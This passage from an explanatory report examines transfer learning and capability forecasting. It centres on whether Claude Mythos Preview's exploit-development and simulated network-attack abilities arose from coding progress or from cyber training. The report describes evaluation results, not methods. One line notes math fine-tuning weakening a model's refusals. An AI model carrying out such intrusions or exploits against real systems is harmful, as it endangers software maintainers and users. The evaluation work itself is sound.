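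Gevers and Daelemans then controlled for the models' size, family and scores on three benchmarks unrelated to common sense. None of the correlations remained statistically significant. This is consistent with the benchmarks mostly measuring general capability, although 23 models are too few to detect modest effects after so many adjustments.

The researchers got a more favourable result in a second test, where they fitted a formula to five model families and used it to predict the sixth. On False Beliefs, a formula using only model size and the unrelated benchmarks had an R² of −0.28, which is worse than predicting the average for every model. Adding commonsense scores raised it to 0.48, meaning the formula explained nearly half the variation. On TRIP, adding them raised R² from 0.04 to 0.45. So commonsense scores did contain extra information about these two tasks.

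Matching the subjects more closely did not improve prediction. Benchmarks of social common sense, for example, were not consistently better at predicting social tasks. Overall, pairs with matching subjects correlated more weakly than other pairs. Several tasks had fewer than 100 questions, and the models had between 1 and 72 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest current systems. The results resemble Goudarzi and colleagues' finding that a shared method mattered more than a shared topic in mathematics.

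Predictions from one benchmark to another work better when the two are nearly the same test. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) applies item response theory to individual questions. Each question has its own difficulty and slope, and a model's ability is assumed to stay the same across tests. If the slope is 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 73 per cent chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly and a 27 per cent chance on one of difficulty 2.

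The researchers used 6,612 versions of language models with up to a billion parameters, saved at different stages of training. They estimated each version's ability from ARC Easy, a set of simple school science questions, and predicted how scores on the harder ARC Challenge would grow with training compute. The predicted curve closely followed the real one. In a smaller experiment with 12 models, ability estimates from the 2024 AIME mathematics exam also predicted results on the 2025 exam.

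These forecasts depend on the difficulty of every target question, which the researchers estimate from other models' answers. The method can therefore predict how a new model will do only on a test that other models have already taken. It also assumes that both tests measure the same ability. It failed to predict trends on three of the ten benchmarks in the main experiment, where the questions were too similar in difficulty to distinguish the models.

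### Predicting from what a task demands

Forecasters can also compare tasks by what they require instead of by their subject. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced a method for this, ADeLe, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They rated questions from 0 to 5 on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and how unusual the question is. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

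GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, using written descriptions of each level. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people on a sample of the questions. The ratings often differed from what the benchmarks' names suggest. For example, a civil-service exam meant to measure logical reasoning also made considerable demands on several other abilities.

The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, on questions where no other demand is higher. A 405-billion-parameter Llama model, for instance, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Adding harder questions would lower its average score but should leave this estimate about the same.

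Zhou and colleagues also trained a small program for each model to predict, from a question's 19 numbers, whether the model would answer it correctly. They scored each program by the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a question the model gets right than to one the model gets wrong, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They then averaged the scores over the 15 models, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

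| Questions to predict | Average accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of the program's training | 0.81 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of its training | 0.75 |

A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the text of each question did as well on familiar tasks (0.84) as predictions based on ratings of what the question demands. It was less accurate on new tasks (0.79), and its accuracy fell much further on new benchmarks. Demand ratings therefore seem to transfer better than details of wording. Predictions based on the ratings still became less accurate as the questions became less familiar, especially for models trained to reason at length.

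ADeLe avoids the problem of the five invented systems because it compares many questions within a single model, so growth in compute from one model to the next can't create the pattern. A successful prediction still doesn't prove transfer. A model may do well on two tasks with similar demands because its developer trained it separately on both.

The tests also leave large gaps. All the questions were text, so we can't infer from them whether ability ratings carry over to images or audio. Few questions required understanding other people or physical space. The most capable model tested was OpenAI's o1, which newer models have long surpassed. Even when they were run, the tests had too few very hard questions to find the limits of the best models.

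### What a forecaster can extrapolate

If a developer releases a new general-purpose model with published mathematics and coding scores, a forecaster can reasonably use the ECI to estimate its score on a well-known science benchmark, because many earlier models have been scored on all three tests. The estimate should have a wide margin of error, and a wider one if the developer is known to specialise. A few results on closely similar tasks would improve the estimate, as they did for Fang and colleagues' image datasets.

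The same scores are much weaker evidence of whether the model can operate desktop software. The forecaster might expect computer use to improve over the next year, since it has improved in the past, but should estimate its current level from tests of computer use. For a task with no results, ratings of its demands may help if the model has already attempted questions with similar demands. If the task involves a new kind of input or combines demands that none of those questions combined, even a good record on earlier benchmarks does little to rule out a large error.

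Correlations are least useful for predicting what would happen if developers changed their plans. A regulator can't determine from them whether a model trained without hacking exercises would still learn to hack, and a developer can't determine whether cutting its mathematics budget would harm coding. Those answers depend on transfer, which is also the issue in the dispute over how Claude Mythos Preview acquired its cyber ability.

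## Whether coding progress produced the cyber ability of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, but gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers. The model was unusually good at breaking into software, and Anthropic wanted maintainers of important systems to fix security weaknesses in them before similar models became widely available.

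In Anthropic's account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," and called them "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". If that is right, training a model to write and repair ordinary software can also teach it to attack software, because both tasks use the same weights.

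Cyber ability includes at least two tasks. Vulnerability discovery means finding a flaw in a program, and exploit development means turning a known flaw into a working attack. The evidence for sudden improvement is much stronger for exploit development.

### How large the improvement was

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed an average of 16 steps and never finished.

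AISI then received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, that difference could easily be due to chance. But the newer checkpoint was also the first model to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Neither simulation had active defenders or penalised a model for setting off alarms, so the results don't show whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended network.

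Anthropic's own tests show a larger difference in exploit development. Given flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same Anthropic researchers, reports results on ExploitGym, an academic benchmark of 898 flaws that developers have since fixed. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15.

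Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compares Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025, using a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

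These figures are for the version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April, which The Decoder reports was the newer of the two that AISI tested. The earlier checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, and some sceptics who saw little difference between Mythos and GPT-5.5 were looking at its results.

Epoch AI found it unclear how much better Mythos Preview was than older models at discovering vulnerabilities. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily audited program that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

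### A by-product or a target of training

In both security work and ordinary programming, a model reads unfamiliar code, guesses what it does, runs it and revises the guess. A model that gets better at finding the cause of a crash should therefore get better at recognising when the crash is dangerous. Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that the same improvements help the model both repair and exploit flaws.

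A gradual improvement in general skill can also produce a sudden jump in completed attacks. If an attack has 32 steps and a model has the same chance of success at each, raising that chance from 90 to 97 per cent raises the chance of completing the attack from about 3 to 38 per cent. This is only an illustration, because real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry one that fails. But it fits the AISI results, where the average number of steps completed rose by a little over a third while full completions went from none to three in ten. The jump is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic trained the model to carry out attacks.

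The rival explanation is that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyber tasks, using reinforcement learning. The tasks suit this kind of training because checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one, a program can do the checking, and there is an enormous amount of public software to practise on. A developer that already trains models to write code in isolated test environments could adapt those environments to security. Anthropic had also built security tests to check its models for dangerous abilities. On this view, larger-scale pre-training brings broad but modest gains, and a very large gain in one field usually means that a developer worked on that field. The argument rests on what would have been practical and on the pattern of scores, not on knowledge of how Anthropic trained the model.

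Coding also plays a large role in the rival explanation. Reinforcement learning can't reward a model that never succeeds, so the model needs enough programming skill to solve some of the security tasks before training on them can improve it. Progress in coding therefore helped under both explanations, which differ on whether it was enough.

Mythos Preview's cyber ability could also have come from both general progress and deliberate work on cyber skills. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) described the cyber skills of the company's earlier models as by-products of general progress, but said that the company had since assigned a small team to improve them. The team worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to find and repair flaws and to test simulated systems for weaknesses. It avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation. Sonnet 4.5 matched or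 beat Claude Opus 4.1, a more expensive model released two months earlier, on many cyber skills. Anthropic didn't publish a comparison with a version of Sonnet 4.5 that lacked the extra work, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from that work.

Anthropic's undated job advertisement *Research Engineer* describes a "Cybersecurity RL" team that builds reinforcement learning tasks for the company's production training runs. The team's stated aims are also defensive, such as secure coding and repairing flaws. Neither document shows that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on such tasks. If it did, the company's April 2026 statement could still be accurate, since a model can be trained to find and fix flaws without being explicitly trained to exploit them. The attacking skill would then be a by-product of defensive training as well as of progress in coding.

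These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Expected pattern of gains | If Anthropic retrained the model without security tasks |
|---|---|---|
| General progress | Cyber scores rise along with coding and agent scores | Almost the same cyber ability |
| Direct training on attacks | Cyber scores rise much more than coding scores, especially on tasks like those in training | Most of the jump disappears |
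| Defensive training that carried over to attack | Finding and repairing flaws improve most, and exploitation improves less | Part of the jump disappears |

### Why the public evidence doesn't settle it

The pattern of gains fits more than one explanation. Mythos Preview improved most clearly at exploitation, which seems to count against purely defensive training. But earlier models were already good at finding flaws and had much more room to improve at exploitation, so general progress could also have produced the largest visible gains there.

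Anthropic's figures for overall progress give the by-product account some support. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports results on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its models improved between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the later part of the trend as in the earlier part, depending on where Anthropic divided the two. General capability therefore seems to have risen unusually quickly at about the same time as cyber ability. The estimate for Mythos Preview has wide error bars, because few of the benchmarks were hard enough for it, and most of them are internal. Anthropic attributes the faster progress to advances by its human researchers but keeps the details confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether those advances were general or related to security.

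Coding and cyber abilities have also grown at similar rates. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. It puts the doubling time for METR's software tasks at 4.2 months. This is what one would expect if coding progress drove cyber progress, but as with the invented coding and law networks, matching trends don't prove transfer. They fit the "contingent" explanation as well as the "deep" one.

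Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI doesn't help much either. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier coding model, to identify software vulnerabilities. If OpenAI also trained GPT-5.5 to do this, that model's results can't show what general progress achieves without security training.

Training records would be much more informative, especially if they showed which reinforcement learning tasks Anthropic used, how it rewarded them and how much training it devoted to each. The system card describes training only in general terms, as pre-training on a mixture of web pages, other datasets and synthetic data, followed by "substantial post-training and fine-tuning". Scores from successive checkpoints would also help. If the model's exploit score rose while it was training only on ordinary programming, that would be good evidence of transfer from coding. AISI tested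 two checkpoints but didn't report what training came between them.

Even complete training records might leave some doubt. Qwen improved at mathematics after training only on chat, so finding security tasks in the records would not prove that Mythos Preview needed them for its cyber ability. A better test would be to retrain the model without those tasks, using the same compute, and compare the two versions, but that would be very expensive for a model of this size.

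Anthropic knows what it trained the model on, so its denial deserves more weight than an outsider's guess from benchmark scores. But the denial covers explicit training for "these capabilities", and Anthropic hasn't published an experiment that separates the effect of coding from the effect of defensive security work. Coding progress very probably contributed to the model's cyber ability, but it is still unknown how much of the jump it can explain.

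### What to test, and when to test again

The model needed cyber tests whichever side of this dispute is right. If the ability was a by-product, a list of the training tasks would not have shown it directly. If Anthropic trained for it, the company would have known, but an outside evaluator without the list would not. Results from the previous model were also a poor guide. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and its success rate at developing exploits without help was close to zero. A month later, the company announced Mythos Preview, which often succeeded at developing them.

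Evaluators can still use related results to decide when to look more closely. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be very capable in general. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour internal review before letting its staff use a model widely. Those signs were a good reason for caution, but Anthropic learned how well the model could exploit software only from its security tests.

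Even another security benchmark may not be close enough to replace a direct test. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic used from Cybench, a popular collection of security puzzles, in each of 10 trials, so the score can't show how much more the model can do. Cheng and colleagues say that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for Mythos Preview when Anthropic released it. On ExploitBench, a newer benchmark, every model they tested could trigger the flaws it received, so a test that stopped there would have shown little difference between them. But Mythos Preview reached the highest level of control on 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model did so on any of them under the same conditions. The only other success was on two flaws, by a model using a proprietary set of tools.

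A low score can also mislead. When the first checkpoint failed to finish Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such equipment. The model had got stuck in the ordinary computer network before it reached the industrial part. The newer checkpoint's success shows the warning was justified. The same caution applies between modalities. Claude models have tended to do worse on vision tests than on agent tasks, but a poor score at interpreting pictures would not have set an upper limit on what Mythos Preview could do with code.

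The two checkpoints are also relevant to when a developer should test a model again. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, requires regular reports on the risks of its models. If the company releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview met this condition and published its assessment in the system card. It also says that the policy's requirements weren't the reason it restricted access.

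This rule lets the developer judge what counts as significant, and it requires a published discussion instead of any particular test. It is also tied to the release of a model, but AISI found that its estimates could change noticeably with a later version of the same model. An evaluator who treated the first AISI result as final would have believed the model still could not complete Cooling Tower. A safer rule would require new tests after any substantial further training, even if the model keeps its name.

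A model's measured ability can also rise without further training. In AISI's simulations, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 on CyberGym, a benchmark of known flaws in real software. The model reproduced 28.9 per cent of the flaws when it had $2 to spend on each, and 66.7 per cent when it had 30 attempts at each, at about $45 per flaw. An old result can therefore understate what a model can do once computing gets cheaper or tools improve, and developers should repeat their tests when users can afford many more attempts than the original evaluators allowed.

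Developers can also act before test results are conclusive. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* states that the company treated the model as having "High" cyber capability, and applied the matching safeguards, without definitive evidence that it had reached that threshold.

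## Why transfer is strongest within a modality, and where the rule fails

Writing software and attacking it both involve reading and producing code, so whatever carried over from one to the other in Mythos Preview stayed within text. Most of the strongest examples of transfer also stay within one modality. For the same amount of source and target training, the transfer gain tends to be larger when both tasks take the same kind of input. This rule describes averages, so it doesn't guarantee a gain for any particular pair of tasks, and a pair from two modalities can do better than a pair from one.

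### What the tasks have in common

The table compares some of the earlier cases by what the source and target share. It leaves out the shared statistical methods, which can spread without any learned features, and the benchmark correlations, which don't establish transfer.

| Source and target | Input | Features or strategy | Output | Training data | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then other web photographs | Same | Many shared | Same | Similar | Strong gain |
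| ImageNet, then retinal scans | Same | Probably few shared | Same | Different | Better ImageNet networks hardly help |
| Combinatorics, then probability problems solved by the same method | Same | Strategy shared | Same | Different problems | Gain |
| Probability, then probability problems solved by another method | Same | Only the topic shared | Same | Different problems | Loss for Qwen |
| Written scripts, then questions about videos | Different | Strategy shared | Mostly the same | Similar scenes | Gain |
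| Recognising a colour, then drawing it | Same kinds of data | Concept shared | Different | Similar scenes | None without further training |

The input column doesn't predict the results well, since tasks with the same input produced gains, losses and no effect. Shared features or strategies predict the results better, provided the form of the output also matches. But the results influenced some of the judgements about what two tasks share, so the table can suggest this explanation but not test it.

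### One scale for both kinds of transfer

These experiments used different models and measures, so their gains are hard to compare. *High-Modality Multimodal Transformer* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) measured transfer within and across modalities on a single scale. The researchers trained a small network on a source, fine-tuned it on a target, and subtracted the loss of a network trained only on the target from its loss. A positive difference means negative transfer. To calculate the distance between two inputs, they set any negative difference to zero, then added the differences for both directions. A distance of zero therefore means that neither direction did harm, but not necessarily that either one helped.

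| Pair | Distance |
|---|---|
| Sentiment and humour, same modality (text, audio or video) | 0 in all three cases |
| Sentiment and humour, different modalities | 0 in four cases, 0.4 and 0.5 in the others |
| Pictured digits and spoken digits | 0.2 |
| Spoken digits and the audio for sentiment or humour | 4.1 and 4.4 |
| Pictured digits and the video for sentiment or humour | 20 in both cases |

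The rule holds narrowly for sentiment and humour but fails for digits. Pictures and recordings of digits transferred to each other far better than the recordings did to other audio, presumably because the task was the same.

This is weak evidence about current systems, because the models had only a few million parameters and the digits were unlike everything else in the study. Liang and colleagues also note that sentiment predictions depend mainly on the words. The video and audio may therefore have helped or hurt transfer very little, which would make their distances small even if the modalities were not similar.

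### Two linear tasks

A simple example shows how two tasks with identical inputs can have a lot in common or very little. Suppose every picture has a list of numerical features, x, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A source network has learned the weighted sum s = a · x. The correct answer on the target task is a different weighted sum, y = b · x. An engineer freezes the source network and trains only a multiplier for its output. The best multiplier explains this share of the target's variation:

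R² = (a · b)² / (‖a‖² ‖b‖²) = cos² θ

θ is the angle between the two lists of weights, a and b. The source output explains 81 per cent of the variation in the target if the cosine of θ is 0.9, but only 9 per cent if it is 0.3. Both targets use the same pictures and features, so knowing the modality doesn't help to tell them apart.

If the source is a text task instead, a has one weight for each text feature and b has one for each image feature, so the angle between them is undefined until both kinds of input are mapped into a common space. Mehra and colleagues' upper limit on the target loss has the same restriction, because it assumes that both tasks share an input space, such as colour images.

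Mapping between modalities can lose information. If the mapping adds unrelated noise with the same variance as the source output, the explained share falls by half, from 81 to about 40 per cent. That is still more than four times the 9 per cent from the poorly matched task within one modality. On this account, modality matters because mapping can lose information and because tasks with the same input more often have similar weights, though neither has to be true of a given pair.

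### Low-level statistics

One explanation for the rule is that data of one kind share simple properties. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) noted in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that networks trained on natural images tend to learn the same first-layer detectors, which respond to stripes at various angles and blobs of colour. These detectors are useful for almost any picture, whatever the task, but have no obvious use for text.

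In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) tried to separate such properties from the reuse of visual features. They trained networks on photographs, clip art, quick sketches and chest X-rays, starting from either ImageNet weights or random ones. ImageNet weights helped most on the photographs but also helped on the sketches and X-rays.

The researchers then cut the target images into square blocks and shuffled them. Smaller blocks destroy more of the shapes, and the smallest, single pixels, preserve only the collection of pixel values. On photographs and clip art, the relative advantage of ImageNet weights shrank as the blocks got smaller, as expected if the network was reusing features. On sketches it did not shrink in this way. Shuffling also drastically slowed training for networks that started from random weights, while pre-trained networks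 kept learning at a fairly steady speed.

Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that reused features and low-level statistics both contribute, and that the statistics matter especially for training speed. The shuffling shows that recognisable shapes can't account for the whole benefit, but it is less clear that pixel statistics account for the rest. Trained weights may simply be a better starting point than random ones, which may also be why BERT layers improved an image classifier in *Better Together*.

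Other measurements support feature reuse. Neyshabur and colleagues compared pairs of networks trained on chest X-rays, using a similarity measure that is 1 for matching features. In an early group of layers, two networks fine-tuned from ImageNet weights had a similarity of 0.82, while two trained from scratch had 0.01. In the last group, the figures were 0.16 and 0.04. The fine-tuned networks had evidently kept the early features and adapted the later ones. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) reports a similar pattern, and finds that networks begin adapting their features at an earlier layer when there is more target data. It also reports that the networks' weights changed least where transfer learning helped most.

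Low-level statistics explain part of the advantage of transfer within images, but they can't explain why transfer varies so much between image tasks. All 26 tasks in *Taskonomy* used the same pictures, with the same pixel statistics, yet some source tasks were much more useful than others.

### A shared encoder or tokeniser

Transfer may also be strongest within a modality because data of one kind pass through the same components. If every picture goes through one image encoder, improving that encoder can help every image task. A text task can benefit only if some later part of the model improves too.

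Liang and colleagues compared several ways of sharing networks among four datasets, with inputs ranging from video to hospital records. A single model that shared everything averaged 68.7 per cent, while separate models averaged 70.2 per cent. The best version, which averaged 71.4 per cent, had several networks and used the measured distances to decide which inputs should share one. Replacing the measured distances with random ones lowered the average to 70.1 per cent. Sharing an encoder therefore helped when the inputs had something in common, but forcing all of them through one network lowered performance.

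Transfer doesn't require a common encoder either. Many models that answer questions about pictures combine a separately trained image encoder with a language model. A small network between the two converts image features into a form the language model can use, which is the mapping that the linear example requires. An image task can then draw on what the language model learned from text.

*When 2D Tasks Meet 1D Serialization* (2026) shows that the way a model receives its input can still matter a great deal. One task it covers is matrix transposition, which turns the rows of a grid of numbers into columns. Text presents the grid as one long sequence, so neighbours within a column are far apart, while a picture keeps them together. When the researchers trained a separate model for each grid size, accuracy from text fell from 92.7 per cent on 12-by-12 grids to 0.8 per cent on 20-by-20 grids,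 while accuracy from pictures stayed at or above 90 per cent.

The numbers and the task were the same in both versions, so input format alone can determine whether a model learns something. The experiment measured learning rather than transfer, but it suggests that a model may learn different solutions to two tasks with the same logical content if one is presented as text and the other as an image.

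### Competition for capacity

Modalities trained together also compete for a model's parameters. In Khandelwal and colleagues' formula, the capacity terms were better supported than the transfer terms, and Liang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. As they divided their model into more groups, it grew from 1.07 million to 4.23 million parameters and its average score rose from 68.4 to 71.2 per cent. Some of that gain may come from the extra parameters and some from separating unlike inputs. The comparison with random distances suggests that it also matters which inputs are separated.

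Competition between tasks can explain why adding images to a text model's training sometimes makes it worse at text. It explains much less when the model learns the tasks one after the other. If the features learned from the first task are frozen, the second task can't compete with it, but transfer still depends on how well those features suit the second task. Tasks within a modality can also compete, as when DINOv3 lost local detail while getting better at recognising whole images.

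### Overlapping data

Transfer may also look strong because the source training already covered the target task. Two collections of web photographs can share identical or very similar pictures, and a large text collection may include a benchmark's questions and answers. A model that has memorised this material will score well without transferring any skill. Fang and colleagues suspected a milder effect, in which ImageNet networks do well on other web photographs partly because they trained on similar ones.

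Even when no examples are repeated, correlations in the data can look like transfer. In another of Mohamud and Brink's examples, Alice's network tells cats from dogs, and Bob adapts it to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones. If most of the dogs are outdoors and most of the cats are indoors, Alice has unknowingly solved much of Bob's problem.

In the linear example, suppose the source depends only on one feature and the target only on another, so the cosine between their weights is zero. If the two features have a correlation of 0.8, the source output still explains 0.8², or 64 per cent, of the target's variation. This apparent skill disappears in a home for indoor dogs, where the two features are no longer correlated.

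Overlap of this kind is probably more common within a modality, because a photograph can duplicate another photograph but not a paragraph. It can also cross modalities. Web pages put pictures next to text about the same things, so models trained separately on images and on text may have learned from the same pages. Researchers can test how much of a gain is due to overlap by removing the matching examples from the source data and retraining, or by testing on data in which the usual correlations are reversed. Without such a check, a gain between similar datasets is an upper estimate of the model's gain on new material.

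### Whether representations converge

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as networks improve, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learned from. If they are right, mapping between text and images should get easier as models improve, and the rule that transfer is strongest within a modality should weaken.

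Their main evidence compares which items two models treat as similar. Take a collection of pictures with captions. For each item i, a vision model finds the k pictures most similar to picture i, and a language model finds the k captions most similar to its caption. The score is the average overlap between the two sets of neighbours:

overlap = average over i of |N_vision(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k

Huh and colleagues found that this overlap rises as the models get larger and more capable, even though neither had trained on the other's kind of data.

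Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) challenged the evidence in *Back into Plato's Cave*. The original test used only 1,024 pictures, so the nearest neighbour of a car might be any other vehicle. In a larger collection, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their neighbours no longer match. The overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 in the small collection to 0.008 in a collection of 15 million. In the larger collections, the overlap between two vision models or between two language models was still 0.35 to 0.62.

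Text and images still agreed at a coarser level. When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 1 per cent of the collection, the overlap stayed about the same as the collection grew. They say this much agreement would be expected from overlapping web data. More detailed captions increased the agreement, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Recent language models with higher scores on reasoning benchmarks no longer agreed more closely with a vision model, although the original trend partly continued on two simpler measures of language ability.

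*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a narrower "Aristotelian" version, which limits the claim of convergence to local neighbourhoods. The paper corrects each similarity score by comparing it with the score for randomly paired inputs. After this correction, the overlap between neighbours still grew with model size, but the similarity of the models' overall layouts largely stopped growing. Koepke and colleagues reply that these neighbourhoods are not very local, because ten neighbours out of about a thousand is again about 1 per cent of the collection.

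In *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues argued that the studies disagree partly because they measure different things. In a larger collection, the ten nearest neighbours are closer to the starting picture, so the test requires finer distinctions, and the fall in overlap is at least partly an effect of scale. They also found a possible flaw in the Aristotelian correction. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and keep the best match, but the best match expected by chance differs between models. For one family of language models, correcting the best match changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the correction did not change the trend's direction. They concluded that whether the overall layout converges remains an open question.

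The point about scale doesn't remove the difference between modalities, because Koepke and colleagues' same-modality pairs still agreed on the same finer test. Present evidence suggests that text and images share broad categories, but that agreement on detail is much closer within each modality.

Text would then be most useful for image tasks whose distinctions people put into words. The results of *Better Together* fit this well, since the sentences helped most with cars and aircraft, where the labels are the names of models. Text should help less with pose, exact position or texture, which captions seldom describe fully. Han and colleagues' finding that no specialised kind of text reliably improved perception is consistent with this, though neither study was designed to test it.

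### The modality gap

CLIP and similar models are trained to match pictures with captions. They turn each picture and each caption into a vector, and training makes matching pairs more similar than mismatched ones. Even after this training, all the pictures cluster in one region and all the captions in another, so a photograph of a dog is still some distance from the caption "a dog". Researchers call this separation the modality gap.

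The training objective helps explain why the gap can persist. For picture i, the loss is

loss_i = −log [exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ)]

where s_ij is the similarity between picture i and caption j, and τ is a constant that controls how much differences in similarity count. Adding the same amount to every similarity doesn't change the loss. Suppose τ is 0.1 and there are two captions. If the right one has a similarity of 0.3 and the wrong one 0.1, the model gives the right caption a probability of 88 per cent. It gives the same probability if the similarities are 0.9 and 0.7. The model therefore has to put the right caption closer than the wrong one, but it doesn't have to put it close.

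Shifting all the image vectors towards the caption vectors to close the gap distorts their arrangement and makes CLIP considerably worse at classification, as Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) show in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*. The two modalities can therefore be usefully related even when their vectors are far apart, and removing the gap doesn't by itself improve transfer.

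They also found that the relationship is much the same in models trained independently. They could convert one model's picture vectors into another's with little more than a rotation (or, strictly, an orthogonal map, which can include a reflection) and a shift of the average. The same rotation, fitted to pictures alone, also lined up the two models' captions. But both models had trained on matched pairs of pictures and text, so the result doesn't show that models trained on one modality would arrive at the same arrangement.

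### Failures within a modality

Some of the clearest failures of transfer within a modality occur in text, where developers train and test models most heavily. Mathematics training made Qwen worse at using tools, and imitating mathematical solutions made it much less likely to refuse harmful requests, even though all of these tasks were in writing.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) looks for the reason in models' internal states. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read these states, to distinguish states labelled "recovering" from those labelled "failed". They trained a probe on each of 25 text tasks and tested it on the others. In both models tested, probes worked better on tasks that required the same type of reasoning as the training task. When the researchers shuffled the reasoning types among the tasks 100,000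 times, no shuffle produced as large a difference. Arithmetic tasks in particular seemed to share an internal code that extended only partly to other tasks. Some probes did worse than chance on a new task.

A probe that works on two tasks doesn't prove that training on one would improve the other. But we would expect this result if the useful way to divide text tasks is by the type of reasoning they require, and it agrees with Goudarzi and colleagues' results on mathematics.

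Training on one image task can also hurt performance on another. *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned models on each of 13 perception tasks separately and tested them on all the others. Some tasks improved performance on others and some reduced it, and in a 32-billion-parameter model this pattern held across different random seeds. Positive transfer increased with model size.

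The form of the answer can also limit transfer, even when the concept is the same. *Where a New Concept Must Enter* (2026) describes teaching 56 new concepts to a model that both interprets and generates images. Teaching a concept through generation improved understanding about 36 per cent as much as direct training did, and teaching it through understanding improved generation about 54 per cent as much. The difference between the two figures could be due to chance.

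After the model learned through generation, its accuracy at picking the right match from four options rose from 25 to 60 per cent, but its ability to name the concept without being given options did not improve. An evaluator who used only one of these tests would have reported either substantial transfer or none.

### Successes from text to images

The best evidence for transfer in the other direction, from one modality to another, comes from models that answer questions about pictures. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Transfers from Text to Vision?*, built more than 150 of them from 34 language models in seven families. All had the same type of image encoder and went through the same visual training, so differences in their final accuracy came mainly from the language models. The researchers reduced each language model's results on more than 200 text benchmarks to one score, S, and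 fitted this formula:

P = A · S + (B₀ − B_m · S) · ln D + P₀

P is average accuracy on 35 image benchmarks, P₀ is a baseline, and D is the amount of multimodal training data. A measures how much text ability carries over, B₀ measures how much the model gains from multimodal data, and B_m reduces that gain for stronger language models. With the values fitted to models without instruction tuning, doubling the multimodal data adds about 1.1 percentage points. With 50 billion tokens of it, raising S by 0.3 adds about 5 points. S varied by about 0.7 across the models with up to 8 billion parameters, so the choice of language model made a considerable difference.

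Li and colleagues then predicted the results for two versions of a 72-billion-parameter model they had not used in the fit. Their predictions were off by 1.9 and 0.7 points at the start of the accuracy curve. Predictions for whole families left out of the fit were also fairly close.

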